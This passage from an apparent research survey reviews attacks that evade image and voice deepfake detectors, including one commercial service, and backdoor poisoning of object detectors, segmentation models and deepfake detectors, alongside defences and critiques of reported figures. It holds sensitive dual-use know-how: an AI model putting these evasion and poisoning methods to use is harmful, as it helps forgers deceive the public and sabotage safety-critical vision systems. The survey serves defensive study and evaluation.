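ARMOR++ had advantages over most of the other attacks. Its perturbation budget could rise to 16/255, while the attacks that did not use language models were limited to 8/255. It also ran the surrogates about 13,400 times per image, compared with 300 for MI-FGSM and about 5,000 for AutoAttack's PGD. Without the step that raises the budget, ARMOR++ still fooled ViT-B/16 on 37.4% of the low-quality images. The larger limit is therefore probably not the main reason for its lead, unless the language model often chose a high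 budget at the start.

Removing the description of the face cut this success rate from 44.3% to 21.8%, and removing the language model's adjustments cut it to 28.7%. With no language models or adaptive steps, the rate was 1.2%. That is worse than plain MI-FGSM, so the default settings must have been poor, and comparing the full attack with them exaggerates the benefit of using language models.

The similarity figures also make it unclear exactly which images the hidden models received, so the 44.3% figure needs confirmation. On the low-quality set, ARMOR++ fooled the surrogate ResNet-50 with all 713 images, at an average similarity of 0.981. The 316 images that fooled ViT-B/16 averaged 0.691. If both averages described the same altered images, the remaining 397 would have to average about 1.2, but the maximum is 1. Korgialas and colleagues note that the selected images may differ between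 detectors, but their method describes a single final image chosen without any information from the targets.

### Ready-made adversarial images

Testing a deepfake detector against transfer attacks normally requires training surrogates and computing new perturbations. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) provide a fixed set of adversarial images to use instead. They started with 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 images from four generators, then perturbed each one at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, using PGD on the average loss of seven deepfake detectors. This produced 72,000 adversarial images, and the current release adds two more sets of the same size made with other attacks.

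RAID defines the attack success rate as the relative fall in AUC, so a drop from 0.93 to 0.34 is a success rate of about 63%. This rate can't be compared with the share of fakes that get through. The attack also makes real photographs look fake, which can push the AUC close to zero.

Before building the set, Eddoubi and colleagues tried the seven models one at a time as surrogates. At 16/255, perturbations from a CLIP-based model cut the AUC of other CLIP-based models by at least 77.6%, but cut that of two convolutional models by no more than 5.5%. Perturbations from either convolutional model worked very well on the other and poorly on most of the CLIP-based models. These results agree with Mamede and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

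When the team attacked six of the models together, the AUC of the seventh fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, but in most cases the six included a model closely related to the seventh. RAID's effect on nine models outside the group varied more. At 16/255, OmniAID's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and DDA's from 0.93 to 0.34, while the AUC of the other seven fell by 12.6% to 27.7%.

Some of those smaller losses may not come from the attack. Random noise within the same budgets lowered the AUC of the original seven models by an average of 9.8% to 15.9%, depending on the budget. Eddoubi and colleagues report no such control for the nine outside models. They say that a model that fails on RAID is not robust, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

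### Commercial services

The transfer studies above mostly attack research models, but Eddoubi and colleagues also ran a small test on two commercial services, Sightengine and HIVE. They submitted 50 real images and 50 generated ones, and then the RAID versions of the generated images.

| Service | Real images recognised | Generated images recognised | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 100% | 66% | 0% |
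| HIVE | 100% | 60% | 44% |

Sightengine caught 33 of the 50 fakes before the attack and none of them after it. HIVE caught 30 before and 22 after, a drop of about a quarter. Even without the attack, each service missed at least a third of the fakes.

The team also tested a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online in 2023. Sightengine rated it as fake with 70% confidence, then as real with 91% confidence after the team added a perturbation computed on a single open model. An attack can therefore transfer to a commercial service, but Eddoubi and colleagues call their results preliminary because they tested few images. The test had no control with random noise, and the services do not publish their models, so the results don't explain why Sightengine was so much easier to fool than HIVE.

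## Removing or replacing the traces of forgery

Most of the attacks in the last two sections add a small perturbation to a finished fake. A forger can also remove the traces that a deepfake detector relies on, hide them under an ordinary edit, or generate the picture with fewer of them. Some of these attacks need no access to a deepfake detector. Most set no limit on how far a pixel may change, so their success rates mean little without a measure of how much the attack degrades the picture.

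### Rebuilding a fake from patterns in real photographs

A GAN draws a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of features, which leaves a faint checkerboard texture. Blurring weakens this texture but does not remove it. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *FakePolisher*, rebuilt the whole picture instead:

1. The program analyses 50,000 real photographs of faces and finds 10,000 basic patterns that reproduce them well when added together. These patterns form the columns of a matrix D, the "dictionary".
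2. It works out how much of each pattern the fake face y contains.
3. It adds the patterns back together in those amounts:

 ŷ = D Dᵀ y

Combinations of the dictionary's patterns can reproduce faces but reproduce the checkerboard poorly, so the face survives while the checkerboard is weakened. For example, suppose neighbouring pixels in real photographs always had equal brightness, so the dictionary held only the pattern "both equal". A fake with neighbouring values of 104 and 100 would then be reconstructed as 102 and 102, which removes the alternation. An attacker can use the method without knowing the GAN or the deepfake detector.

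Accuracy fell by an average of 47 percentage points, and by up to 93, across three deepfake detectors and 16 generators. One of the detectors, which also identifies the generator, correctly attributed 99.91% of ProGAN faces before they were rebuilt, but labelled 88.90% of the rebuilt ones as real photographs. For three other generators, it labelled 46% to 55% of the rebuilt faces as real.

The accuracy of a second deepfake detector, which examines the frequency spectrum, fell from 88.99% to 16.42%. This result is harder to interpret because the detector chooses among five sources, so guessing would score 20%, and the figure does not show how many fakes passed as real.

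The rebuilt faces from these tests had a structural similarity of 0.96 to the originals. Similarity fell as low as 0.82 for other kinds of images, probably because the dictionary was built from faces. A second version of the method, which rebuilds small patches, handles such images better but takes much longer.

### Matching the statistics of real photographs

GAN faces also tend to have too few very bright and very dark areas and too much fine detail. Hou, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency*, correct these differences with an attack called StatAttack. It makes a smooth change to the exposure, applies a blur whose strength varies from pixel to pixel, and adds noise. The program adjusts all three edits to minimise:

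MMD( φ(edited fakes), φ(real photographs) )

Here φ denotes a surrogate's internal features. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of features are. In its simplest form, it is the distance between their averages.

StatAttack moves fakes towards real photographs, which different deepfake detectors should all accept. An ordinary attack can stop as soon as a fake crosses the surrogate detector's threshold, possibly in a region where no real photographs lie, and another detector may still reject that fake.

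With full access, StatAttack fooled four pixel-based deepfake detectors 95.7% to 100% of the time. Its advantage when transferred to other detectors depended on the generator. On ProGAN faces, edits computed on a ResNet-50 fooled the other three models 51% to 78% of the time, compared with 23% to 32% for a refined momentum attack with a budget of 8/255. On faces altered by the generator StarGAN, the rates were 39% to 88% for StatAttack and 37% to 75% for the momentum attack. Against two frequency-based detectors, StatAttack succeeded only 11% to 26% of the time, though the older attacks never exceeded 9%.

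StatAttack's success depends heavily on noise, which is limited by a budget, and not only on natural-looking edits such as blur. The transfer rate from ResNet-50 to a DenseNet was 31.0% without the noise, compared with 70.3% without the blur.

### Ordinary face enhancement

Many people smooth their skin or sharpen their features in photographs before posting them, without trying to evade deepfake detectors. In *Realism to Deception*, Saeed, Ul Haq and Malik (2025) applied six kinds of enhancement to fake faces and tested six deepfake detectors on the results. One method, FabSoften, smooths blemishes and then restores some skin texture. Another, GFPGAN, is a generative network that repairs blurred or damaged faces.

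The table gives results on FaceForensics++, a standard set of manipulated videos. The success rate is the share of all fakes that a deepfake detector labelled real.

| Enhancement | Success rate across six deepfake detectors | Average structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 36–42% | 0.984 |
| Edge-preserving blur | 41–48% | 0.995 |
| Removal of high frequencies | 42–59% | 0.937 |
| FabSoften | 56–65% | 0.953 |
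| GFPGAN | 56–69% | 0.875 |
| FabSoften, then GFPGAN | 71–77% | 0.866 |

The success rate of "up to 75.12%" in the abstract is an average for two deepfake detectors on this dataset. The highest single rate was 87.39%, on another dataset. All these rates include fakes that would have fooled the detectors without enhancement, and Saeed and colleagues do not report that share separately.

GFPGAN probably works well because it redraws much of the face, replacing the traces of forgery with its own. It can also change a person's apparent age and skin, which is a drawback if the fake has to resemble a specific person.

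Retraining helped mainly against the enhancement used in training. The Xception model had an AUC of 21% on fakes treated with both FabSoften and GFPGAN. Training on such fakes raised it to 90%, but training on fakes treated with FabSoften alone raised it only to 23%. Saeed and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for genuine photographs with the same enhancements, which a model that had merely learned to recognise GFPGAN would also reject.

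### A network trained to disguise fakes

Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, train a network called Tricker to alter fakes for them. An earlier study, *Adversarial Reality* (2025), had introduced the idea with a simpler network, which succeeded about 82% of the time with full access. Tricker works on AI-generated pictures in general, not just faces:

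1. The attacker chooses one deepfake detector and collects 4,000 pictures from one image generator.
2. Tricker, a network with about 8 million parameters, takes in a picture x and outputs a new version x̃. It compresses the picture and expands it again, with direct connections between the two halves that preserve fine detail.
3. The deepfake detector, whose parameters stay fixed, gives a probability that x̃ is real.
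4. The program adjusts Tricker's parameters to minimise:

 L = −2 log p_real(x̃) + 5 · RMSE(x, x̃)

5. After training, Tricker alters each new picture in a single pass, without using the deepfake detector again.

RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between the two pictures, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The first term adds 9.2 to the loss if the deepfake detector gives a picture a 1% probability of being real, and 0.02 if it gives 99%. The average change that Tricker made, 5.74 brightness levels out of 255, adds 0.11. Once Tricker fools the detector, most of the remaining loss therefore comes from the visible change, and further training improves the picture. In the team's tests, the success rate levelled off within a few passes through the data, but image quality kept rising.

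Awad and colleagues trained a separate Tricker for each of 20 pairs of a deepfake detector and a generator. Before the attack, the four detectors caught an average of 90.36% of the fakes. With full access to the detectors, Tricker cut this recall to 0.71%. Two gradient attacks with a budget of 16/255 did about as well. MIG, an integrated-gradient attack with momentum, reduced recall to 1.56%, and MuMoDIG, a refinement of MIG, reduced it to 0.35%.

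Tricker's images were more consistent in quality than those from the gradient attacks, but not always better. The table shows the structural similarity between the original and altered images.

| Deepfake detector | Tricker | MIG | MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 0.937 | 0.752 | 0.749 |
| GramNet | 0.951 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| RINE | 0.968 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| SPAI | 0.958 | 0.836 | 0.984 |

The comparison tests the gradient attacks at only one perturbation budget. A smaller budget might have fooled D³ and RINE with less damage to the picture. Tricker's own worst failures include faint rings and over-bright patches.

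Tricker is much faster once trained, taking about 13 milliseconds per picture. Whether the training pays off depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to alter:

break-even number = training time / (time per picture for the other attack − time per picture for Tricker)

For D³, training Tricker took about 9,580 seconds, while MIG needed 15.78 seconds per picture, so Tricker becomes faster overall than MIG after 608 pictures. GramNet's gradients are quick to compute, so on that detector Tricker becomes faster than MuMoDIG only after 5,954 pictures.

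A trained Tricker usually worked on pictures from generators not used in its training, but there were exceptions. When versions of Tricker were trained against D³ on pictures from other generators, D³ still detected 42.58% of pictures from BigGAN.

Transfer between deepfake detectors was much less even. A Tricker trained on RINE cut GramNet's recall to 6.20% on pictures from unfamiliar generators. When Tricker was trained on GramNet instead, RINE still caught 96.36% of the fakes, about as many as without an attack. RINE uses features from the general image model CLIP, while GramNet is a small convolutional network that analyses texture. On average, detectors that Tricker had not been trained against kept a recall of 67.96%, compared with 45.8% under MIG and 51.1% under MuMoDIG, so Tricker, though fast, transfers less well than either.

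Tricker is also more fragile than MIG. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the deepfake detector it had trained against caught 32.15% of the fakes, compared with 0.46% for MIG. On other deepfake detectors, compression alone lowers average recall to 55.07%, and compression with Tricker lowers it to 54.78%, so Tricker adds almost nothing on average. Awad and colleagues cite the 54.78% as evidence that compression improves Tricker's transfer.

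### Steering the generator

A forger who controls the image generator can search for an image that evades detection instead of editing a finished one. Carlini and Farid did this by changing StyleGAN's input, and *AVA* (2024) varies facial attributes inconspicuously. The forger can also change the generator itself. According to *TIGA* (Du, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the *Adversarial Diffusion Model* (2026) trains part of a diffusion model to produce images that evade detection. The generator then depends on the deepfake detectors used in training.

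TIGA leaves the diffusion model unchanged and steers it while it draws. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise gradually, in this case over 50 steps. At each step, TIGA does the following:

1. The diffusion model predicts what the finished face will look like.
2. Three surrogates supply a gradient, the direction in which the preview should look more real to them. The program recomputes this direction every five steps.
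3. The program mixes this direction with random ones to make ten trial directions uₖ. It moves the preview z a small distance ρ forwards and backwards along each, and asks the target for the probability p that each version is real:

 φₖ = [ p(z + ρuₖ) − p(z − ρuₖ) ] / 2ρ

4. It averages the trial directions, weighted by φₖ, combines the result with earlier steps and nudges the unfinished picture that way.

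If ρ is 0.05 and the two probabilities are 0.44 and 0.40, then φₖ is 0.4. A direction that lowers the probability gets a negative weight, so the attack moves in the opposite direction. The changes are largest in the early steps, and the later steps blend them into the image.

The attack takes fifty steps, each with ten trial directions and two queries per direction, for a total of 1,000 queries per face. Du and colleagues set the same limit for rival query attacks. The attacker also needs numerical scores, because a verdict of only "real" or "fake" would usually be the same for both versions of the face tested in each direction.

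TIGA fooled each of four target deepfake detectors on every face that the detector had first recognised as fake. Two other attacks averaged over 99.6%, so TIGA's advantage is mainly in image quality. On a measure of visible distortion where lower is better, TIGA scored 20.2 and the other two scored 24.9 and 64.3. The surrogates and targets were all trained on images from the same diffusion model, which probably made the surrogates' gradients more useful. TIGA's average success rate fell to 82.84% without the queries and to 93.54% without the surrogates.

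Du and colleagues then tested the faces on five deepfake detectors that the attack had not used. The ranges cover the four choices of target.

| Unseen deepfake detector | Ordinary generated faces labelled real | TIGA faces labelled real |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 77.9% | about 100% |
| DIRE | 90.6% | about 100% |
| Uni | 21.3% | 47–68% |
| Effort | 22.1% | 67–86% |
| PGC | 4.3% | 22–49% |

The first two detectors already classified most of the fakes as real, so only the results for the last three provide much evidence about transfer. All five detectors had been trained on images of objects made by other generators, and might do better after training on faces.

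TIGA has no original picture to preserve, so it can change skin tone or hair colour. These changes matter little for an invented profile picture, but the method does not disguise an existing picture or video.

### Filters that work on a whole class of fakes

An even simpler attack passes every fake through one fixed filter. *Malafide* introduced it for speech, where the filter replaces each value in the recording with a weighted sum of the values around it. Galdi, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *2D-Malafide*, applied the idea to faces. Their filter m is a square grid of weights, and the program chooses the weights that make a deepfake detector's "real" score s as high as possible over many fakes pᵢ:

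maximise over m: Σᵢ s(pᵢ ∗ m)

The symbol ∗ means applying the filter at every position in the picture. Such a filter strengthens or weakens each spatial frequency by the same factor across the picture, so it can suppress a regular trace wherever it occurs. A 3-by-3 filter has only nine weights, and the attacker can reuse it on new pictures of the same kind without recalculating them.

Galdi and colleagues computed one filter for each of five face-manipulation methods. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a deepfake detector misses fakes as often as it rejects real faces. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing. When they had full access to the deepfake detector CADDM, 27-by-27 filters raised the rate from at most 2.5% to between 46% and 52%, while 3-by-3 filters raised it to no more than 4.8%. Training normally stopped once the rate passed 50%,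 so longer training might have raised it further.

The filters computed on CADDM hardly transferred to a second deepfake detector, SBI. Its error rates were 2% to 10% with the filters, compared with 1% to 7% without them. In some cases the filters made the fakes easier to detect.

The large filters also distorted the faces badly, sometimes beyond recognition. The resulting images could fool an automatic check that no person supervises, but not a human viewer. The small filters kept the faces recognisable but gave them unnatural colours.

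### Voice deepfake detectors

Some voice deepfake detectors take the raw waveform, a list of air-pressure values. Others first convert it into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. This lets them use networks designed for images, including some that Saeed and colleagues tested on faces.

*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) compares six systems of each type on five datasets. It tests them against four simple edits, which need no access to the model, and four gradient attacks. The table gives the average AUC.

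| Attack | Raw waveform | Spectrogram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pitch shift | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Median filter | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Added noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Fewer amplitude levels | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Gradient-sign attack | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.37 |

DeepFool searches for the smallest change to an input that moves it across the decision boundary. PGD degraded the waveform systems by far the most, and they scored nearly all the fakes it attacked as more genuine than real speech.

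The effects varied widely between systems, which the averages don't show. The median filter lowered one waveform system's AUC from 0.73 to 0.12 but raised another's from 0.83 to 0.91. Some edits were also obvious, with pitch shifts of up to an octave. The paper reports little distortion, but mostly for the mildest settings.

The gradient results for spectrogram systems need confirmation because they contain matches that separate measurements would rarely produce. Under all four attacks, one system's AUC equals the group average on every dataset. Each system also has the same AUC on the ASVspoof 2024 dataset whichever attack is used.

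After adversarial training, four of the better systems had an average AUC under attack of 0.76 for waveforms and 0.83 for spectrograms. They had averaged about 0.81 and 0.89 on unattacked recordings.

Attackers can also train a network to disguise fake speech, much as Tricker disguises pictures. In *SHIELD*, Uddin, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained three such networks to fool a group of surrogates while altering the recording only slightly. On the ASVspoof 2019 dataset, one of them, a U-Net, cut the accuracy of the voice deepfake detector RawNet3 from 99.92% to 0.32%. The other two networks left it at 99.21% and 94.54%.

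However, RawNet3 was not generally robust to those two. On In-the-Wild, a dataset of recordings from interviews and online media, all three networks reduced its accuracy to below 23%. The paper does not name the surrogates. If RawNet3 was among them, the 0.32% reflects an attack with full access and is not evidence of transfer.

The SHIELD defence passes each recording through another generative network and compares the input with the output. An attacked recording already carries traces of such a network, so this step should change it less than it changes real speech. A classifier trained on these pairs separated real from attacked speech with an average accuracy above 98% on all three datasets, even when the attack and the defence used different networks. The attacks did not target SHIELD, so these figures do not show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it.

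## Triggers planted in training data

The attacks described so far target a finished model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes earlier, while the model is still learning. They add a trigger, such as a small chequered square, to some of the training images and usually change those images' labels as well. Training then minimises two sums at once:

minimise over θ: Σ_clean L(f(x), y) + Σ_poisoned L(f(x with trigger), y*)

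L is the ordinary training loss and y* is the output the attacker wants. Minimizing the first sum trains the model on its normal task, and minimizing the second trains it to output y* when the trigger is present. Once the model is in use, the attacker only has to place the trigger in the picture and needs no gradients, queries or surrogate model.

### What the attacker has to control

Poisoning is realistic when developers train on data they did not collect. Yuan, Dong and Li (2025), in *Where the Devil Hides*, point out that most deepfake detectors depend on third-party datasets. A company that sells labelled images can alter both the images and the labels. Someone who posts pictures online for others to scrape usually controls only the pictures, so they need an attack that works with correct labels.

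Some attackers can change the training loss as well as the data, such as a contractor who trains the model or a website that offers a pretrained one. *DETOUR* and *BadDet+* both assume this access, which is plausible because many developers start from downloaded models to save money.

The share of training images the attacker has to alter varies widely. The first attacks on object detectors poisoned 10% to 30% of the training set. In *CIS-BA*, the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success on one test video levelled off once about 0.9% of the training images were poisoned.

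### Four goals against object detectors

Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, gave the first systematic account of backdoors in object detectors. Their attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and has no part in the training. The trigger is a half-transparent chequered square, and the target class is "person". The four attacks differ in how they change the labels:

- **Generation** adds a false box labelled "person" around the trigger.
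- **Regional misclassification** puts a trigger on each object and relabels that object as a person.
- **Global misclassification** uses one trigger in the corner of the image and relabels every object as a person.
- **Disappearance** puts a trigger on each person and deletes that person's box.

The table shows attack success rates against models trained on poisoned COCO images, before and after fine-tuning (further training) on clean PASCAL VOC images. For generation attacks, the rate is the share of triggers that produce a false person. For the other attacks, it is the share of targeted objects that change class or disappear.

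| Attack | Images poisoned | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN, fine-tuned | YOLOv3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 93.8% | 92.1% |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 62.8% | 59.4% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 47.4% | 48.5% | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Disappearance | 20% | 80.0% | 57.4% | 63.0% | 50.9% |

The square made fewer than 5% of people disappear from the output of clean models, so it does not hide people simply by covering them. Chan and colleagues suggest that generation survives fine-tuning because the model only has to retain the trigger. Misclassification also depends on what the model has learned about the object's real class, which can differ between the two datasets. After fine-tuning, the attack still made the model label 38% of cars as people, but only 5% of televisions.

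These misclassification rates can overstate the attack's effect, because an object detector can report two labels for the same object. *BadDet+* repeated the regional attack on three object detectors, which reported the false label for more than 99% of the triggered objects but still reported the true label for 45% to 76% of them.

BadDet+ suppresses the true label by adding a penalty to the training loss for every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object:

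penalty = −log( 1 − σ(z − τ) )

Here z is the raw score for the object's true class, τ is a limit, and σ converts the difference into a probability. A score 3 below the limit adds 0.05 to the loss, and a score 3 above it adds 3.05. With the true class suppressed, the ordinary loss pushes the model towards the attacker's class or towards "no object". With this added term, the true label remained on only 1.5% to 3.2% of triggered objects, while the false label still appeared on at least 97%.

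The same penalty made objects of any class disappear 97% to 98% of the time. Attacks that changed only the training data succeeded 29% to 62% of the time on Faster R-CNN and FCOS, a one-stage object detector. The paper concludes that data poisoning alone is unreliable, though two such attacks exceeded 97% on a third model, DINO. Those two attacks lowered DINO's mAP on clean images from 50.4 to 41.6 and 38.0, while BadDet+ lowered it to 44.4.

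BadDet+ worked less well with physical triggers than with digital ones. It made detectors miss 93% to 98% of traffic signs with digitally added blue squares, depending on the model. On a separate set of signs with physical triggers, they missed 60% to 85%.

An attack can also fail when the trigger is not in the position used during training. *DETOUR* reports results for an older attack that always used the same position during training. It made DETR misclassify objects 85.23% of the time when the trigger was in that position, but only 4.45% of the time when averaged over positions across the whole image. DETOUR's own attack therefore uses pictures of a mug taken from several angles and inserts them at random sizes and positions during training.

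### Poisoned labels in segmentation

Earlier backdoors in segmentation models mainly made them label objects as background. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of mislabelling on street scenes: cars as people, cars as road, road as cars, and pavement as road. Their framework, BadSeg, can also limit an attack to individual objects that carry the trigger, or to objects that meet a further condition, such as red cars.

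The attacker can alter part of the training data but cannot see the victim's model, so they first train a surrogate on similar images. BadSeg uses it to choose the trigger's shape, size, position, number and opacity. These are choices between fixed options, which have no gradient, so BadSeg replaces each choice with a weighted mixture (the Gumbel-Softmax method):

ηᵢ = exp( (log ξᵢ + Gᵢ) / τ ) / Σⱼ exp( (log ξⱼ + Gⱼ) / τ )

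Here ξᵢ is the current probability of option i, Gᵢ is random noise, and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. Without the noise, two options with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 keep those weights when τ is 1, but their weights become 0.98 and 0.02 when τ is 0.1. The mixture therefore gradually turns into a single choice as τ falls.

BadSeg also uses the surrogate to find classes with similar internal features, because a model learns to confuse these more easily. Cars and road are one such pair, probably because they often appear together.

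Zhang and colleagues measure success as the share of the attacked class's pixels that receive the chosen label. This rate was 91% to 98% across the four attacks and three networks. The attack caused 94% of car pixels to be labelled as road, but only 75% of pedestrian pixels, 41% of rider pixels and 1% of train pixels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on trains to their rarity in the dataset.

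Optimising the trigger's shape brought little benefit. Four shapes performed within 3 points of one another, and a logo slightly outperformed the circle that the search had chosen for making the model label cars as road. The trigger's position and the number of triggers mattered more. Moving the trigger off the car reduced the car-to-road attack's success from 94% to 70%, and using five triggers instead of one raised the pavement attack's success from 49% to 93%.

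The version for SAM changes the training masks instead of class labels. The trigger made SAM distort a mask, erase it or add a false one, each with a success rate of 91% to 92%.

### A passcode for deepfake detectors

In *Where the Devil Hides*, the attacker is a data provider who can later sell triggers to forgers. A generator network takes a face and a 100-bit passcode and produces a faint pattern that suits that face. A second network tries to read the passcode back from the altered picture. The generator's training loss is:

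L = 2 · L_dis + 1.5 · L_rec + L_sup

L_dis measures the visible change and L_rec the errors in the recovered passcode. L_sup applies only when the provider leaves the labels correct.

A provider willing to falsify labels adds the trigger to real faces and labels them fake. A deepfake detector trained on these images then classifies real faces with the trigger as fake, which could help someone discredit a real video.

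The version with correct labels is more useful to a forger. The provider adds the pattern to real faces and keeps their "real" labels. Normally a model could ignore the pattern, because the face itself already looks real. L_sup prevents this by making the altered face look fake to an existing deepfake detector. The trigger then becomes the best remaining clue that the face is "real", and a forger can add it to a fake.

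The provider also adds patterns made with wrong passcodes to many other images and leaves their labels correct, so that only one passcode activates the backdoor. The table shows the range of results across eight deepfake detectors. Their accuracy without poisoning was 96.3% to 98.6%.

| Poisoning method | Success with correct passcode | Success with wrong passcode | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
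| False labels | 98.8–100% | 0–2.2% | 95.1–99.0% |
| Correct labels | 90.1–97.7% | 0–8.5% | 96.3–98.9% |

Yuan and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 5%, which excludes the images with wrong passcodes. These make up half of the real faces or half of the fake ones, about a quarter of the training set, so the provider alters nearly 30% of all images. A smaller set of wrong-passcode images also worked.

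### Why normal test scores look normal

An ordinary test set does not contain the trigger, so it measures only performance on the task in the first sum of the training loss. For one of Yuan and colleagues' models, a ResNet-50, accuracy on clean images even rose after poisoning, from 97.32% to 99.02%.

Like mIoU, mAP may not reveal a backdoor that affects a single class, even when the trigger is present. In *BadDet*, the disappearance attack on YOLOv3 lowered the average precision for people on COCO from 75.3 to 32.1, but mAP over all 80 classes fell only from 53.9 to 53.5.

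Some backdoors reduce a model's performance on clean images, but a buyer may have no clean model to compare it with. The pavement attack lowered PSPNet's clean mIoU from 58.9 to 49.1, though Zhang and colleagues describe the backdoored model's performance as comparable to the clean model's. A developer who had also trained PSPNet on clean data would notice the drop, but someone who received only the poisoned data might blame the architecture.

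### Removing a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest remedy, but it often leaves much of the backdoor in place. *BadDet+* fine-tuned its traffic-sign models on 50 or 100 clean images, and the disappearance attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time in most cases. For BadSeg, fine-tuning with 10% clean data reduced the attack's success rate to between 49% and 58%. The passcode attack still succeeded at least 98.7% of the time after fine-tuning with 5% clean data.

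Pruning removes the parts of a network that respond least to clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. It had almost no effect on BadSeg. Yuan and colleagues pruned 99% of the units in a deepfake detector's last convolutional layer and then fine-tuned it, but the correct-label attack still succeeded 89% of the time. With anti-backdoor learning, which uses training losses to find and counteract suspicious examples, the attack succeeded 84% of the time. Heavy blurring almost disabled the trigger but also degraded the image of the face.

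### Finding triggered images and poisoned models

Chan and colleagues' own defence, Detector Cleanse, checks images for triggers. It blends features from 100 clean objects into each predicted box and measures how uncertain the model becomes about the class. A trigger that creates a false person tends to keep the prediction unusually certain, while one that hides a person can make it unusually uncertain.

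On 500 clean and 500 triggered images, the method was 91.3% accurate for generation attacks and 88.6% for disappearance attacks. The paper reports miss rates of 6.3% and 9.0%, but its accuracy and error figures add up to 100%, so the miss rates are probably percentages of all 1,000 images, not just the triggered ones. In that case, the method missed about 13% and 18% of the triggered images.

Three similar checks borrowed from image classification did little better than guessing on BadSeg, with AUCs mostly close to 0.5 and never above 0.66. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because changing the labels of only some pixels leaves the statistics of the whole image nearly unchanged.

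Another approach is to inspect the model before using it. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor can affect an object detector's candidate boxes even on clean images. Suppose 40% of the objects in the training data are people. A clean model should assign about 40% of its candidates to that class, while a model with a backdoor that favors that class might assign 55%. Their method, DistScan, counts the candidates in each class before non-maximum suppression (NMS) and flags the model if the shares differ too much from those in the training data.

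In tests of backdoors that affect every object in a scene, the scanner DistScan correctly classified 96.99% of 288 models as clean or backdoored. All the backdoored models had passed a minimum accuracy test on clean images. ODSCAN, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger, classified every model as clean. The 96.99% figure is somewhat optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose the decision threshold that worked best on the same models. On another 360 models, which covered three of the BadDet attacks and newer architectures, DistScan's average AUC was 0.87. DistScan needs accurate class counts for the training data, which a malicious supplier could falsify.

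In *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) try to make a poisoned object detector usable without identifying the trigger. Their program makes 45 damaged copies of each image, using 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at three strengths. A diffusion model repairs the copies, and the detector runs on each one. The program then groups matching boxes across the copies and keeps only groups of at least ten. This removes a false object if it appears in too few copies, and reveals a hidden person only if they reappear in enough of them.

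The table gives the range of attack success rates for YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on two datasets. The last column is for a Poké Ball sticker, a trigger that looks like a real object and that the diffusion model might restore along with the rest of the scene.

| Attack | Chequered square, no defence | Chequered square, ODPure | Poké Ball, ODPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 88–95% | 2–17% | 20–46% |
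| Disappearance | 69–100% | 19–28% | 18–35% |
| Generation | 65–100% | 0% | 7–29% |

ODPure largely preserved accuracy on the other objects, but a disappearance rate of 19% to 28% is still high for a car that must detect pedestrians. Zeng and colleagues found plain-coloured triggers even harder to neutralise. Repairing and processing 45 copies of every frame would also be difficult at driving speed.

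## Defences and how they have held up

A defence can stop every attack in its own tests and still be weak, because an attacker who knows how it works can design a new attack around it. The classic example is defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke. It makes an image classifier so confident that the gradients used for attacks shrink by a factor of 10³⁰, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025). The smaller gradients stalled earlier attacks but did not make the classifier's decisions any harder to change.

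An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence, and it can be very simple. Dong, Wei and Lin, in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, blamed the poor results of earlier defences on a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. Their defence, RobustDet, adds a small network that classifies each image as clean or attacked, and the object detector then uses different filters for each type. They reported a mean average precision (mAP) of 41.5 under attack.

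Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, attacked the published model with projected gradient descent (PGD), keeping the budget at 8/255 and changing only the step size. Earlier tests had used steps as large as the whole budget. With steps of 2/255, mAP fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended detector. The added network recognised only large perturbations, so an attack using several small steps evaded it.

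### Adversarial training for object detectors

Adversarial training doesn't try to recognise attacks. It trains the model on attacked images with the correct labels:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

The inner maximisation attacks the current model f, usually with PGD, and the outer minimisation trains the model on the attacked images in the ordinary way. Training requires new attacks throughout because the model keeps changing. With ten attack steps per image, it takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

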